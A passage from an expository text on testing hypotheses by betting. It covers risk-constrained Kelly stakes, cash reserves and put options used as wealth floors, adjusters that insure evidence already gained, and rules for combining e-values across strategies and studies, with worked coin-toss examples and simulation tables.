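Instead of choosing a fraction and accepting whatever risk comes with it, a bettor can start from the risk. Busseti and colleagues look for the bet with the fastest growth among those that keep the probability of wealth ever falling below x under some limit β. In general, no formula gives this probability for an arbitrary bet, and the problem is hard to solve. They replace the limit with a simpler and stricter condition. Let M be the multiplier from one round, and choose λ = log β/log x, so that x^λ = β. The condition is

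E[M^(−λ)] ≤ 1,

where the expected value is under the true distribution of the data.

To see that this is enough, let W be her wealth and consider W^(−λ), the product of the factors M^(−λ) from all the rounds so far. It starts at 1, and each round is fair or unfavourable to someone holding it. Stop the game the first time W falls below x. The expected value of W^(−λ) is still at most 1, and W^(−λ) is never negative. In every run that falls below x, it is more than x^(−λ) at the moment of stopping. Those runs alone therefore contribute more than x^(−λ) × P(wealth ever falls below x), unless that probability is zero. Since the total is at most 1,

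P(wealth ever falls below x) < x^λ = β.

The condition depends on x and β only through λ, so one choice of λ limits the chance of falls of every size. Suppose the bettor wants at most a 10% chance of losing more than 30% of her starting wealth. Then λ = log(0.1)/log(0.7) = 6.46, and her chance of losing more than half is at most 0.5^6.46, or 1.1%.

For the coin in the running example, suppose she will accept a 1% chance of ever falling below 1/8. Then λ = 2.21, and the largest stake that meets the condition is 0.326, about 65% of the Kelly bet. Her wealth grows at 0.113 per toss and takes about 27 tosses to reach 20. Compared with the full Kelly bet, this stake lowers her growth rate by 14% and reduces the bound on her chance of ever falling below 1/8 from 12.5% to 1%.

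### Why a computer can solve it

The new problem is convex, so any bet that no small change can improve is the best bet overall. The multiplier M is the sum of the available bets' payoffs, each weighted by the fraction of wealth placed on it, and expected log M is a concave function of those fractions. The function y^(−λ) is convex for positive y, and an average of convex functions is convex, so if two bets satisfy the condition, any mixture of them does too. Standard software can therefore find the best bet when the number of outcomes is finite, and Busseti and colleagues print a program of a few lines for this. For continuous outcomes they use a slower method based on random samples.

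With a single bet on a coin, the bettor chooses only the stake. At a stake of zero, E[M^(−λ)] equals 1. For a favourable bet, it falls at first as the stake rises, and because it is convex, it rises back above 1 only once. The permitted stakes therefore run from zero to some maximum. Growth increases with the stake up to the Kelly stake, so the best choice is the Kelly stake if the condition permits it, and otherwise the maximum permitted stake, which is a fraction of the Kelly stake.

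The same argument covers tests for the mean of a bounded observation, where the bettor also chooses a single number each round. In such a test, risk-constrained bets are ordinary fractional Kelly bets, and the risk constraint determines the fraction. The two methods can differ when there are several bets to combine, as in a test of whether a die is fair, because fractional Kelly shrinks all the bets by the same factor, while risk-constrained betting may also change their proportions.

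### What the simulations found

Busseti and colleagues simulated two games, each with 19 risky bets and the option of holding cash. In the first game, each round had 100 possible outcomes. Most payoffs were between 0.7 and 1.3 per unit staked, but a few were as low as 0.2 or as high as 2. In the second game, returns came from a mixture of two lognormal distributions, a common model for share prices. They ran each strategy 10,000 times for 100 rounds and counted how often wealth fell below 0.7.

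| Game | Bet | Growth per round | Probability of losing over 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 outcomes | Kelly | 0.062 | 0.397 |
| 100 outcomes | Constrained, λ = 6.456 | 0.043 | 0.073 |
| 100 outcomes | Constrained, λ = 5.5 | 0.047 | 0.099 |
| Lognormal mixture | Kelly | 0.077 | 0.569 |
| Lognormal mixture | Constrained, λ = 6.456 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| Lognormal mixture | Constrained, λ = 5.7 | 0.043 | 0.101 |

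Setting λ = 6.456 guarantees a risk below 10%, and the simulated risks in the two games were 7.3% and 8.0%. A bettor who can simulate her game can therefore lower λ until the simulated risk reaches her limit. Doing so raised growth by about a tenth in both games.

In the first game, fractional Kelly with a 10% risk grew at only about 0.035, so the constrained bet grew about a third faster for the same risk. The Kelly bettor concentrated on one bet, whereas the constrained bettor spread some of her money over others. In the second game, fractional Kelly did about as well as the constrained bet. A theorem of Robert Merton's probably explains this. For lognormal returns in continuous time, the best portfolio for any power utility is a fixed multiple of the Kelly portfolio. The function y^(−λ) in the risk condition is also a power of wealth.

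Approximations that assume small bets can be badly wrong when a rare loss is large. Hsieh and Barmish consider a gamble that earns 15% of the stake with probability 0.95 and loses 95% of it with probability 0.05. As a test, this is a bet against a null probability of 0.864. The Kelly stake is two thirds of wealth, and wealth then grows at a rate of 0.040 per round. The usual approximation, the mean return divided by the mean squared return, gives a stake of 1.43 times wealth. A bettor who caps this at 1, her entire wealth, still loses wealth at a rate of 0.017 per round. The aGRAPA rule uses the same approximation, which is another reason to clip its bets.

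Hsieh and Barmish also limit the expected size of the largest fall from a peak, rather than from the starting wealth. In this gamble, that expected fall is about 90% at the Kelly stake, and reducing it to 20% means staking only about a tenth of one's wealth. Growth then drops to 0.009, less than a quarter of the maximum. That is a lot of growth to give up in a test, where falls from a peak matter less than they do to an investor.

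### What carries over to a test

Reducing the stakes doesn't affect the false-rejection guarantee, so the bettor may switch between full, half and risk-constrained Kelly, provided she chooses each stake before seeing the observation it is placed on.

The drawdown guarantee is much more fragile because it depends on the true distribution. For the coin at 0.75, the half-Kelly bettor has at most a 0.1% chance of ever falling to 1/8. If the true probability of heads is 0.6, the exponent drops from 3.25 to 0.59, which raises the bound to 29%. The actual probability is at least 25%, because one tail cannot take her from above 1/8 to below 3/32. If the coin is fair, she is certain to fall to 1/8 eventually unless she stops first.

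She can protect herself by applying the condition to the smallest effect she considers plausible. For bets on heads, E[M^(−λ)] falls as heads becomes more likely, so a stake that meets the condition at one heads probability also meets it at every higher one. With λ = 1, a stake of one quarter meets it at 0.625, so the half-Kelly bettor's chance of ever falling to x is at most x whenever the heads probability is 0.625 or more. She cannot extend a useful guarantee down to 0.5, because no bet on a fair coin is favourable.

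As of late 2026, statisticians seem not to have taken up risk-constrained Kelly betting for sequential tests, and they more often cap the stake. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses bets between 0 and 0.5 to test whether a language model's average risk of error is below a set limit. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) uses aGRAPA with a cap because large bets can lose wealth quickly. A cap of one half limits the damage from one bad observation but gives little protection against a run of them. The full-Kelly bettor on the running coin never stakes more than half, so the cap would not reduce that bettor's losses.

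Half Kelly appears in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) as a conservative way to weight observations in an estimate, not as a test. The closest work on testing is *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (Taga, Oymak and Shekhar, 2026), which covers tests with a fixed maximum number of observations. It gives conditions under which betting less than Kelly can help a bettor who is ahead of schedule and betting more can help one who is behind. A constant fraction such as half Kelly keeps stakes small even when the bettor is behind and needs larger ones.

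## Cash reserves, options and insurance for evidence

A bettor who stakes a fixed fraction of her wealth can lose nearly all of it if a losing run lasts long enough, however small the fraction. To guarantee herself a minimum, or floor, she can hold money back from the start or buy a contract that pays out when her bets go badly. Another kind of insurance protects evidence she has already gained.

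### A cash reserve

Suppose the bettor sets aside 0.25 in cash and bets the other 0.75 at full Kelly stakes, putting half of the betting money on heads at each toss. If K is the wealth of an ordinary Kelly bettor, hers is 0.25 + 0.75K, which never drops below 0.25. The test is valid because the bets are fair under the null and the cash earns nothing. Cook and Flaherty point out that earning interest on the cash would invalidate the test, since her wealth would grow even if the null were true and she placed no bets.

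To bring her total to 20, K must reach (20 − 0.25)/0.75 = 26.3. Within 20 tosses, she can get there with 9 heads and 0 tails, 10 and 1, 12 and 2, 14 and 3, or 15 and 4. Adding the probabilities of all sequences that reach one of these points gives a power of 0.50, compared with 0.53 for full Kelly.

The reserve bettor first stakes 0.375 of her total wealth, the same as under three-quarter Kelly. To keep the stake at that fraction, the three-quarter Kelly bettor has to move cash into her bets after every loss, so her wealth has no floor. The reserve bettor never adds cash to her bets, so her stake as a fraction of total wealth shrinks as she loses and approaches one half as she wins.

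| Bettor | First stake | Wealth after three tails | Stake after three tails | Floor | Power in 20 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | none | 0.53 |
| Three-quarter Kelly | 0.375 | 0.24 | 0.375 | none | 0.46 |
| Reserve of 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Half Kelly | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.25 | none | 0.12 |
| Reserve of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

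The difference is largest in the last two rows. The half-Kelly bettor and the bettor who keeps half her money in reserve start with the same stake, but the reserve bettor rejects almost four times as often because she bets more heavily once she is winning.

A reserve also delays a long test only slightly. It reduces the bettor's wealth by a fixed factor, while fractional Kelly slows her growth on every toss. At level 0.05, full Kelly needs 22.9 tosses at its growth rate, and the reserve of 0.25 adds about 2.1. At level 0.001, the reserve adds 2.2 tosses, while three-quarter Kelly adds about 4 and half Kelly about 20.

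Any floor under the bettor's wealth makes the test stricter, however she arranges it. If her wealth W can never fall below c, then W − c is the wealth of someone who starts with 1 − c and bets at fair odds under the null. By Ville's inequality, the probability under the null that W ever reaches 20 is at most (1 − c)/(20 − c). With c = 0.25 the bound is 0.038, so she is in effect testing at level 0.038 instead of 0.05.

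### A put option on the test

A put option is the right to sell an asset at an agreed price, called the strike, on an agreed date. Cook and Flaherty treat the Kelly bettor's wealth K as the asset. A put with strike S pays S − K if K is below S on that date, and nothing otherwise. Its fair price is its expected payoff under the null, because the null sets the odds for every bet in the test.

Their example is a put with a strike of 1/4 that expires after three tosses. Three tails leave the Kelly bettor with 1/8, and any other result leaves her with at least 3/8, so the put pays only after three tails. It then pays 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. A fair coin gives three tails with probability 1/8, so the price is 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64.

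A bettor who holds both the Kelly bet and the put therefore has at least 1/4 after three tosses, but she must pay for the put out of her starting wealth. With 1 to spend, she can afford 64/65 of a Kelly bet and 64/65 of a put, which lowers the floor to 0.246. She also overpays by her own estimate. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.75, as she believes, three tails have probability 1/64 and the put is worth only 1/512, an eighth of its price.

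The combination is still a valid test, because cash, the Kelly bet and a fairly priced put are all fair under the null. Cook and Flaherty prove this for any mix of cash, bets and options, bought or sold, as long as every trade is made at the fair price and the total cannot become negative. The total that the bettor compares with 20 must account for what she paid for the put.

She doesn't need anybody to sell her the put, because she can produce the same payoffs by betting. The put is worth 1/64 at the start, 1/32 after one tail, 1/16 after two and 1/8 after three, and a single head makes it worthless. Those are the results of staking 1/64 on tails and letting the winnings ride. Since she is also betting on heads, the two bets partly cancel, and she can simply place the difference:

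| Situation | Kelly part | Put | Total | Net stake on heads | Stake as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1/64 | 65/64 | 31/64 | 0.48 |
| After one tail | 1/2 | 1/32 | 17/32 | 7/32 | 0.41 |
| After two tails | 1/4 | 1/16 | 5/16 | 1/16 | 0.20 |

A third tail loses her 1/16, which reduces her 5/16 to exactly 1/4. As soon as a head comes up, she goes back to staking half. The option is mainly a convenient way to design these stakes. Cook and Flaherty argue that stating the floor and pricing the contract is much simpler than searching for a betting rule that meets the floor.

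*Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) considers an investor who keeps fixed fractions of wealth in a stock, a put and a bond, chosen to maximise growth. The saving in the stakes comes from a put that lasts several tosses. For a coin at even odds, a put that lasts one toss is just a bet on tails. Holding it in a fixed proportion to the bet on heads lowers the net stake by the same fraction each time, as fractional Kelly does.

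### How the put performed

Cook and Flaherty simulated 10,000 tests of 20 tosses, with a 0.75 probability of heads, to compare the put with two other ways to guarantee a final wealth of at least 0.25. The conservative bettor stakes a constant 6.7% of her wealth, chosen so that 20 tails in a row would leave exactly 0.25. The dynamic bettor recalculates before each toss and stakes the fraction that would leave 0.25 if all the remaining tosses were tails. She can bet more after a win and as the end approaches, and on the last toss she stakes everything above 0.25.

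| | Kelly | Conservative | Dynamic | Put option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Average final wealth | 89.4 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 72.4 |
| Average final wealth if not rejected | 5.2 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Average final wealth in the worst 1% of tests that did not reject | 0.043 | 0.904 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The conservative bettor had no chance, since even 20 heads would have raised her capital only to 3.66. She makes tiny bets throughout to protect herself against 20 tails, which has a probability of about one in a trillion under the alternative. The dynamic bettor also starts with tiny bets and often has too few tosses left when she can afford larger ones. The put bettor makes large bets from the beginning.

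Their condition for the floor gives a strike of about 0.31 and a price of about 0.19, which leaves 0.81 for the Kelly bet. Exact counting confirms the power of 0.51. They seem to have overpaid slightly, because 0.19 buys a put on a whole unit of Kelly wealth and the bettor has only 0.81 of a unit to protect. If she buys just the cover she needs, the strike is 0.295, the put costs 0.15 and 0.85 remains for the Kelly bet, which raises her power to 0.52.

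Among all valid bets that guarantee at least 0.25 after 20 tosses, this cheaper version has the highest expected log wealth under the alternative. It is the solution to maximising that quantity when expected wealth under the null must be 1 and wealth must be at least 0.25 in every outcome. Without the floor, the best final wealth is the likelihood ratio K. With the floor, a Lagrange multiplier gives the larger of 0.25 and 0.85K. *Retirement Wealth under Fixed Limits* (2017) derives a plan of the same form for an investor with exponential rather than log utility. The investor puts part of the money into the plan that would be best without a floor and spends the rest on a put that protects it.

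The bettor can also pay for a floor with any wealth beyond the rejection point, which, as Cook and Flaherty remark, has no further use. Suppose she stops at the first toss that takes her to 20 or more, and sells any excess over 20 in advance at the fair price. If the coin is fair, she gets that far in a 20-toss test with probability 0.021, and the wealth she would then have is worth 0.529 in advance. The first 20 is worth 20 times that probability, or 0.423, so the excess is worth 0.106. That pays for a floor of 0.196 at the end of the test, and her power stays at 0.53. If nobody wants to buy the excess, she can get the same result by adjusting her stakes.

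### A late effect and 6,033 genes

Cook and Flaherty also tried puts in their late-effect test, in which the coin is fair for ten tosses and biased for the next ten. A put that expired at toss 20 left power at 0.09, the same as with Kelly betting, and raised the worst-1% average from 0.002 to 0.250. A put that expired at toss 10 raised power to 0.11 but raised the worst-1% average only to 0.010.

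The second put increased power because it paid out after a bad first half, just when betting on heads became worthwhile. The gain is small, but with 10,000 runs it is too large to attribute to chance. Getting it requires knowing roughly when the effect begins, and an investigator who knew that could do better by not betting until then.

Their third study used real data on the activity of 6,033 genes in 50 normal tissue samples and 52 prostate tumours. For each gene, they tested whether activity in the tumours differed from normal. They rescaled the measurements to lie between 0 and 1 with mean 0.5 under the null, and divided the starting wealth equally between a bet on a higher mean and a bet on a lower one. They used two of the tumour samples only to set the size of the bets. The put had a floor of 0.5 and expired after 50 observations, and they estimated its price by averaging the payoffs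 over many simulations under the null.

Kelly betting rejected the null for 34.0% of the genes, and betting with the put rejected it for 31.0%, about 180 genes fewer. Nobody knows which of these genes truly differ, so the drop in rejections does not measure a loss of power. The put raised the worst-1% average from 0.003 to 0.5. It also halved average final wealth, which suggests that for the genes with the most evidence, the put used up about half the starting money. A cash reserve of 0.5 would have reduced average final wealth by the same amount and given the same floor.

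### Insuring evidence already gained

A rejection at 20 stands even if the bettor's wealth falls afterwards. But suppose she has 8.54 after the eight tosses from the start of the report, then throws five tails and falls to 0.27. She can't report the 8.54 as her evidence, because peak wealth isn't an e-value. Under the null, the peak reaches any level y above 1 with probability at least 1/(1.5y), and integrating this bound over all such y shows that the peak has an infinite expected value.

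Dawid, de Rooij and colleagues (2010), in *Insuring against loss of evidence in game-theoretic probability*, worked out how much of the peak she can keep. Let F be an increasing function that she chooses before seeing the data. She can bet in such a way that her wealth always stays at or above F(peak) if and only if

∫₁^∞ F(y)/y² dy ≤ 1.

Functions that satisfy this condition are called adjusters. The proof shows her how to bet. Choose a level u, copy the Kelly bettor until her wealth reaches u, and then cash out for good. This guarantees at least u if the peak reaches u, and nothing otherwise. Now divide the starting money among many such bettors with different levels, and let p(u) be the density of money assigned to level u. When the peak is y, all levels up to y have cashed out, so the guarantee is

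F(y) = ∫₁^y u p(u) du.

The money at level u adds u p(u) to F(y) for every y above u. The integral of 1/y² from u to infinity is 1/u, so this money adds p(u) to the integral in the condition. Adding up these amounts over all levels gives the starting money, which is 1.

For the other direction, suppose the bettor starts with 1 in a fair game and her wealth moves without jumps until she is broke. Her peak wealth reaches y with probability exactly 1/y, so it has density 1/y², and the integral is the expected value of F(peak). Because the game is fair, any payoff she can guarantee has an expected value of at most 1.

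One adjuster is F(y) = √y − 1, for which the integral is 2 − 1 = 1. The matching density is p(u) = 1/(2u^1.5), which leaves a share 1/√y of the money in play when the peak is y. The insured bettor therefore bets the Kelly bettor's stake divided by the square root of the Kelly bettor's peak wealth so far. After the eight-toss run, the insured bettor has 5.26 and the Kelly bettor has 8.54. If five tails follow, the insured bettor still has 2.43, above the guaranteed √8.54 − 1 = 1.92, while the Kelly bettor has 0.27. A second laboratory that continues the test from there has to multiply the insured wealth by 8.2 to reject, or the uninsured wealth by 75.

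She can also place ordinary Kelly bets and report F(peak), here 1.92, as her evidence. This is valid because someone who followed the insured rule would have at least that much. She must still choose F in advance, because otherwise she could wait for the results and pick the function that makes her evidence look strongest.

Insurance slows down an ordinary test. The Kelly bettor's wealth has to reach roughly 100 before the insured bettor's reaches 20. At the Kelly growth rate, that takes about 35 tosses, compared with 23 to reach 20 without insurance. Insurance makes sense when a test may stop short of the threshold and someone else may want to build on the result.

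Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, compare several adjusters. They recommend (y − 1 − log y)/(log y)² as a default because it grows almost as fast as the peak itself. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) uses a similar one, 2y/(2 + log y)², to hold on to evidence from before a change in the data. For the peaks that a test at level 0.05 usually reaches, the square root keeps more:

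| Peak wealth | √y − 1 | (y − 1 − log y)/(log y)² | 2y/(2 + log y)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 21 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 5,239 | 7,996 |

No adjuster can keep a fixed share of every peak, because F(y) = cy makes the integrand c/y, and its integral is infinite for any positive c. In finance, a contract that pays an asset's highest past price is called a lookback option. *Probability-free pricing of adjusted American lookbacks* (Dawid, de Rooij and colleagues, 2011) shows that if the holder may cash in the option at any time, it has a finite price only when the seller promises a suitable function of the peak instead of the peak itself. A bettor who worries about falling far behind what she would have without insurance can leave a share s of her money in the original bets and insure the rest. She then always has at least s times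 the Kelly bettor's current wealth, plus (1 − s) times F(peak).

Insured evidence never falls as an investigator collects more data. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) uses this property when testing many hypotheses at once, where a standard procedure can lose control of false discoveries if the investigator looks for the most favourable moment to stop. An investigator can also obtain evidence that never falls without reporting an adjusted peak. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) gives the example of a single bet that pays 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability under the null, and proves that no adjuster applied to the peak of any e-process can match it.

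Choe and Ramdas found that the adjusted peak also remains valid whatever extra information the investigator uses to decide when to stop. Without the adjustment, some wealth processes are valid only if the decision to stop depends on a summary of the data rather than the raw data. They simulated one such process under a true null and stopped when five zeros in a row appeared in the raw data. Its average value when stopped was 1.39, whereas a valid e-value would average at most 1.

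### What idle cash costs

A 2026 result by Wang and colleagues counts against holding cash. They prove that if a mixture of constant stakes includes some cash, wealth under a true null tends with probability 1 to the cash share, which is 0.25 for the reserve bettor.

They then remove the cash. If W is the wealth of a bettor who always keeps ρ in cash, then (W − ρ)/(1 − ρ) is also a fair wealth process that starts at 1. It is larger than W when W is above 1 and smaller when W is below 1. For the bettor with a reserve of 0.25, this formula recovers the full Kelly bettor's wealth. As wealth grows, the ratio of the new wealth to the old approaches 1/(1 − ρ).

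They extend the result to any strategy on runs where the worst outcome of the next bet would always leave the original bettor with more than ρ. The improved bettor acts as though she had borrowed ρ/(1 − ρ) and put it into the original strategy. She does this by multiplying the original stake, as a fraction of wealth, by W/(W − ρ). If the next bet could take the original bettor down to ρ or below, the improved bettor uses the original stake for that round. For the reserve bettor's first toss, the new stake is 0.375 × 1/(1 − 0.25) = 0.5, as it should be. The floor ρ must stay constant. They believe a floor that changes over time can't generally be removed this way, because the bettor would need money from outside.

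Holding some money in cash does not lower the growth rate. Wang and colleagues give the example of a bettor who keeps half her money in cash and bets the rest by GRAPA, which learns its stake from past observations. She still has the cash if the null is true, and under any alternative her wealth grows at the same exponential rate as GRAPA's, trailing it by a factor of at most about two in the long run. Betting only on observations 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would also protect her from bankruptcy under a true null, but it is much worse under an alternative because her log wealth would grow only like the square root of the number of observations.

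In a short test, a constant factor can matter. The cheaper version of the put guarantees a wealth of 0.25 after 20 tosses and has a power of 0.52. Subtracting 0.25 from the wealth and dividing by 0.75 gives a valid test with a power of 0.56, higher than full Kelly's 0.53. However, the bettor then ends with nothing if 11 or fewer of the 20 tosses are heads and she has not already rejected, which happens with about 4% of biased coins and 75% of fair ones. Whether she should accept this depends on whether she has a use for the 0.25 she would otherwise have left.

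### Capital saved and power lost

A floor on wealth does little to help a bettor reject after a bad start. After three opening tails, the reserve bettor has 0.34, nearly three times the Kelly bettor's 0.125. But 0.25 of that is cash she won't bet, so the remaining 0.094 has to grow by a factor of 211, to 19.75, for her total to reach 20. The Kelly bettor's wealth has to grow by a factor of 160. With 17 tosses left, the reserve bettor's power is 0.06 and the Kelly bettor's is 0.07. The simulated version of the put also has a power of 0.06.

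The money is useful if the test can go on after the planned 20 tosses. A bettor who has 0.25 and applies Kelly stakes to all of it should expect to need at least 33 more tosses to reach a wealth of 20, compared with about 47 if she has 0.043. Cook and Flaherty also suggest saving wealth for other hypotheses. But if the bettor carries her remaining money from one null to another and then reaches 20, she has rejected only the claim that both nulls are true.

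Within the original 20 tosses, the reserve raises her chance of rejecting only if she bets it. Suppose after the three tails she adds the 0.25 to her betting money, stakes half of the full 0.34 on the next toss, and continues at Kelly stakes. The test stays valid because she decides before seeing the toss. Her power rises from 0.06 to 0.22, but her total can now fall below 0.25.

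## Sharing the stake among backers, strategies and studies

Cash reserves and put options protect a bettor who puts one stake on one series of tosses. She can also spread the risk by sharing the test with other backers, dividing her money among several strategies or starting dates, or pooling her results with those of other studies. Sharing the test makes a loss easier to bear without affecting the evidence, whereas dividing the stake or pooling studies changes the evidence.

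### Selling shares in a test

Cook and Flaherty imagine an investigator who has a betting strategy but no money to bet. She sells N shares, each entitling its owner to 1/N of the test's wealth at any time. In their example, the test ends after three coin tosses and the shareholders divide what is left. The N shares cost 1 in total, which is the expected final wealth if the coin is fair. If heads has probability 0.75, the expected final wealth is 1.25³, or about 1.95, so people who believe the alternative expect to nearly double their money.

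If ten backers split a one-unit stake equally, three tails cost each of them 0.0875, whereas a single backer would lose 0.875. Cook and Flaherty point out that some experiments may never happen if one investigator has to put up all the money. But the wealth per unit staked is still 1/8, and the chance of rejecting within 20 tosses is still 0.07. Raising more money at the start doesn't help either. If ten backers put in one unit each, they have 1.25 left between them after three tails, but they need a total of 200 to reject.

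A backer benefits more if she also buys shares in other tests. Suppose she owns a tenth of each of ten tests, each on an independent coin that lands heads with probability 0.75. After three tosses of each coin, her expected wealth per unit is still 1.95, but its standard deviation is 0.39, compared with 1.24 for a single test.

### What a share is worth

People with different beliefs value the shares differently. Someone who gives heads a probability of p expects the full set to be worth (0.5 + p)³ after three tosses, which is 1.33 for p = 0.6 and 0.73 for p = 0.4. Cook and Flaherty argue that the parties must agree on one price and that it should be 1. Nobody needs to pay more, because anyone who can bet on the tosses at even odds can get the same payoffs for 1. But with real money, somebody must take the other side of those bets, and will lose on average if the coin favours heads. The scheme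 therefore needs people who believe the null, or at least doubt the alternative, as well as people who believe the alternative.

A buyer who thinks the shares are cheap may still not want to put all her money into them. If she gives heads a probability of 0.6, she sees a 35% chance of a loss. She maximises her expected log wealth by spending about 38% of her money on shares and keeping the rest in cash.

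The share price also affects how much evidence a given amount of wealth represents. Suppose an investigator starts with 1 in the Kelly bet and buyers will pay 1.5 for the full set of shares. She sells half of them for 0.75 and keeps the other half, so her wealth is 1.25 before the first toss. The extra 0.25 comes from the buyers' optimism and is not evidence about the coin, so she must divide her wealth by 1.25 before comparing it with 20.

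Wang and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Testing by Betting while Borrowing and Bargaining* that getting better odds than the null implies has the same effect. Suppose a casino pays 2.10 for each unit bet correctly on a fair coin. A bettor who puts half her money on heads and half on tails gains 5% on every toss, whatever the result. After 62 tosses she has turned 1 unit into more than 20 without learning anything about the coin. To correct for this, she has to divide her wealth by 1.05 for every toss.

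### Dividing the stake among strategies

Any weighted average of valid wealth processes is valid, because its expected value under the null is the average of theirs. The universal portfolio uses such mixtures, but the components can be any strategies, including ones that learn. If the bettor divides her money equally among k strategies and leaves each part alone, she always has at least 1/k of what she would have had by putting it all on the best one. If the best strategy grows at rate g, she needs at most log(k)/g extra tosses to reach the same wealth.

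The table shows the cost for the earlier mixture of the stakes 0.2 and 0.5, which are the Kelly stakes for heads probabilities of 0.6 and 0.75. The first two rows assume that heads comes up at exactly the stated rate.

| | All at 0.2 | All at 0.5 | Half in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses to reach 20 with 60% heads | 149 | wealth shrinks | 183 |
| Tosses to reach 20 with 75% heads | 37 | 23 | 26 |
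| Power in 20 tosses, heads probability 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

Dividing the stake makes her certain to reject eventually on either coin, but she needs 34 more tosses on the weaker coin and about 3 more on the stronger one.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas call this diversified Kelly betting. By Jensen's inequality, the log of the combined wealth is higher than the strategies' average log wealth unless all their wealths are equal. They suggest adding strategies slowly as the test goes on, so that one of them comes close to the best possible stake. A new strategy starts earning only in the round it joins.

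They also allow the bettor to move money between strategies before each observation. This keeps the test valid but can slow it down. If she restores the equal split before every toss, she always stakes 0.35 of her wealth. Her growth rate on the coin with heads probability 0.6 then falls from 0.020 to 0.008, because she keeps taking money from the strategy that is doing well.

Dividing money among strategies that all bet on heads gives limited protection against an opening run of tails. A bettor who starts with 1 and instead puts half on heads and half on tails, each at a stake of one half, has 1.75 after three tails. But most of that money is in the part that bets on tails, which is the wrong bet if the coin favours heads. The part that bets on heads is down to 1/16 and has to grow 320-fold to reach 20 on its own.

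### Dividing the stake among start dates

Splitting the stake between starting dates gives better protection against early losses. Suppose the bettor puts half her money into the Kelly bet at once and holds the other half until the fourth toss. If the first three tosses are tails, she has 1/16 + 1/2 = 0.56. From then on she stakes half of everything. To reject, she must multiply her wealth by 36, while the ordinary Kelly bettor must multiply hers by 160. Her chance of rejecting in the remaining 17 tosses is 0.38, compared with 0.07 for the ordinary Kelly bettor.

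Her power over the whole 20-toss test is 0.53, the same as with full Kelly, though the match is again partly luck. If she never bet the reserved half, her power would fall to 0.45. The late starter adds no new money, because what she held back was part of her original unit. She may choose when to start during the test, provided she decides before seeing the next toss.

Dividing the stake among several start dates also helps if an effect begins late. Suppose a coin is fair for the first 30 tosses, with five heads in every ten, and then favours heads with probability 0.75. A bettor who starts with 1 and bets it all from the first toss onward has 0.013 left when the effect begins, and needs about 56 more tosses to reach 20. If she divides her money equally among starts at tosses 1, 11, 21 and 31, she has 0.33 when the effect begins and needs about 31 more. If the coin favours heads from the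 beginning, dividing the money is slower, and she needs about 31 tosses to reach 20 instead of 23.

Ramdas and Wang instead divide the stake among sample sizes. For each n, they compute an e-value from the first n observations and give it a fixed weight. The evidence at any time is the weighted sum of the e-values so far, so it never falls. This helps with composite nulls, where the best e-values for different sample sizes may not form a single wealth process. If the weights shrink roughly like 1/(n(log n)²), the reduction in growth per observation tends to zero, so the long-run growth rate is unchanged.

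### Multiplying or averaging across studies

When several studies test the same claim, an analyst can multiply their e-values or average them. Multiplying amounts to staking all the money from one study on the next. It is valid if the studies are independent, or if each study's e-value is still a fair or unfavourable bet under the null given the earlier results. It fails if two laboratories analyse the same data. Suppose both report the same e-value, which under the null equals 20 with probability 1/20 and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 1, but the expected value of the product is 20.

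The average of the e-values is valid however the studies depend on one another. Ramdas and Wang prove that when the dependence is unknown, every valid rule gives at most some weighted average of the e-values and the constant 1, which represents idle cash. They give a short argument for rules that treat all studies alike. Suppose a rule combines e-values of 30 and 10, whose average is 20, into 25. Suppose also that under the null the two e-values are 30 and 10, in random order, with probability 1/20, and are both 0 otherwise. Each then has an expected value of 1, so both are valid. But the rule's result has an expected value of at least 25/20, which exceeds 1, so the rule is not valid.

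Averaging the studies' wealth is cautious, while multiplying it can let one study's low wealth cancel the evidence from the others. Suppose nine laboratories each toss their own coin eight times, get six heads and end with a wealth of 2.85. A tenth laboratory may get the same result, or it may toss a fair coin 80 times, get 40 heads and end with a wealth of 0.00001. The table compares five ways of combining the ten results.

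| Rule | Ten good studies | Nine good, one very bad |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all ten | 35,000 | 0.12 |
| Average all ten | 2.85 | 2.56 |
| Stake half of current wealth on each study | 694 | 180 |
| Half on the product, half on the average | 17,500 | 1.34 |
| Average the ten products that leave out one study | 12,300 | 1,230 |

The bad study barely changes the average, but the average would not have led to a rejection even without it. The last rule belongs to a family that Ramdas and Wang describe, which multiplies the wealths within every group of a chosen size and averages the products. With groups of nine, one of the ten groups contains only good studies, so after a single disaster the average is still at least a tenth of the product of the other nine. If two studies were very bad, every group of nine would include at least one of them. The analyst would then need groups of eight, and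 the average could be as little as 1/45 of the product of the eight good studies. She has to choose the group size before seeing the results. Under any of these rules, a wealth above 20 lets her reject only the claim that all ten coins are fair.

Ramdas and Wang also show that multiplication gives the highest expected wealth of any rule that stakes money on one study after another, provided the studies are independent and each has an expected value above 1 under the alternative. When the nulls are true and the bets are fair, it also gives the largest variance. For ten eight-toss studies of fair coins, the variance is about 57 million for the product and 0.5 for the average. Multiplication stakes all the wealth on each study, so it is the all-in bet applied to studies instead of tosses. As a default, they suggest using GRAPA to choose the stake, with the earlier studies as the data.

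### When only some streams carry a signal

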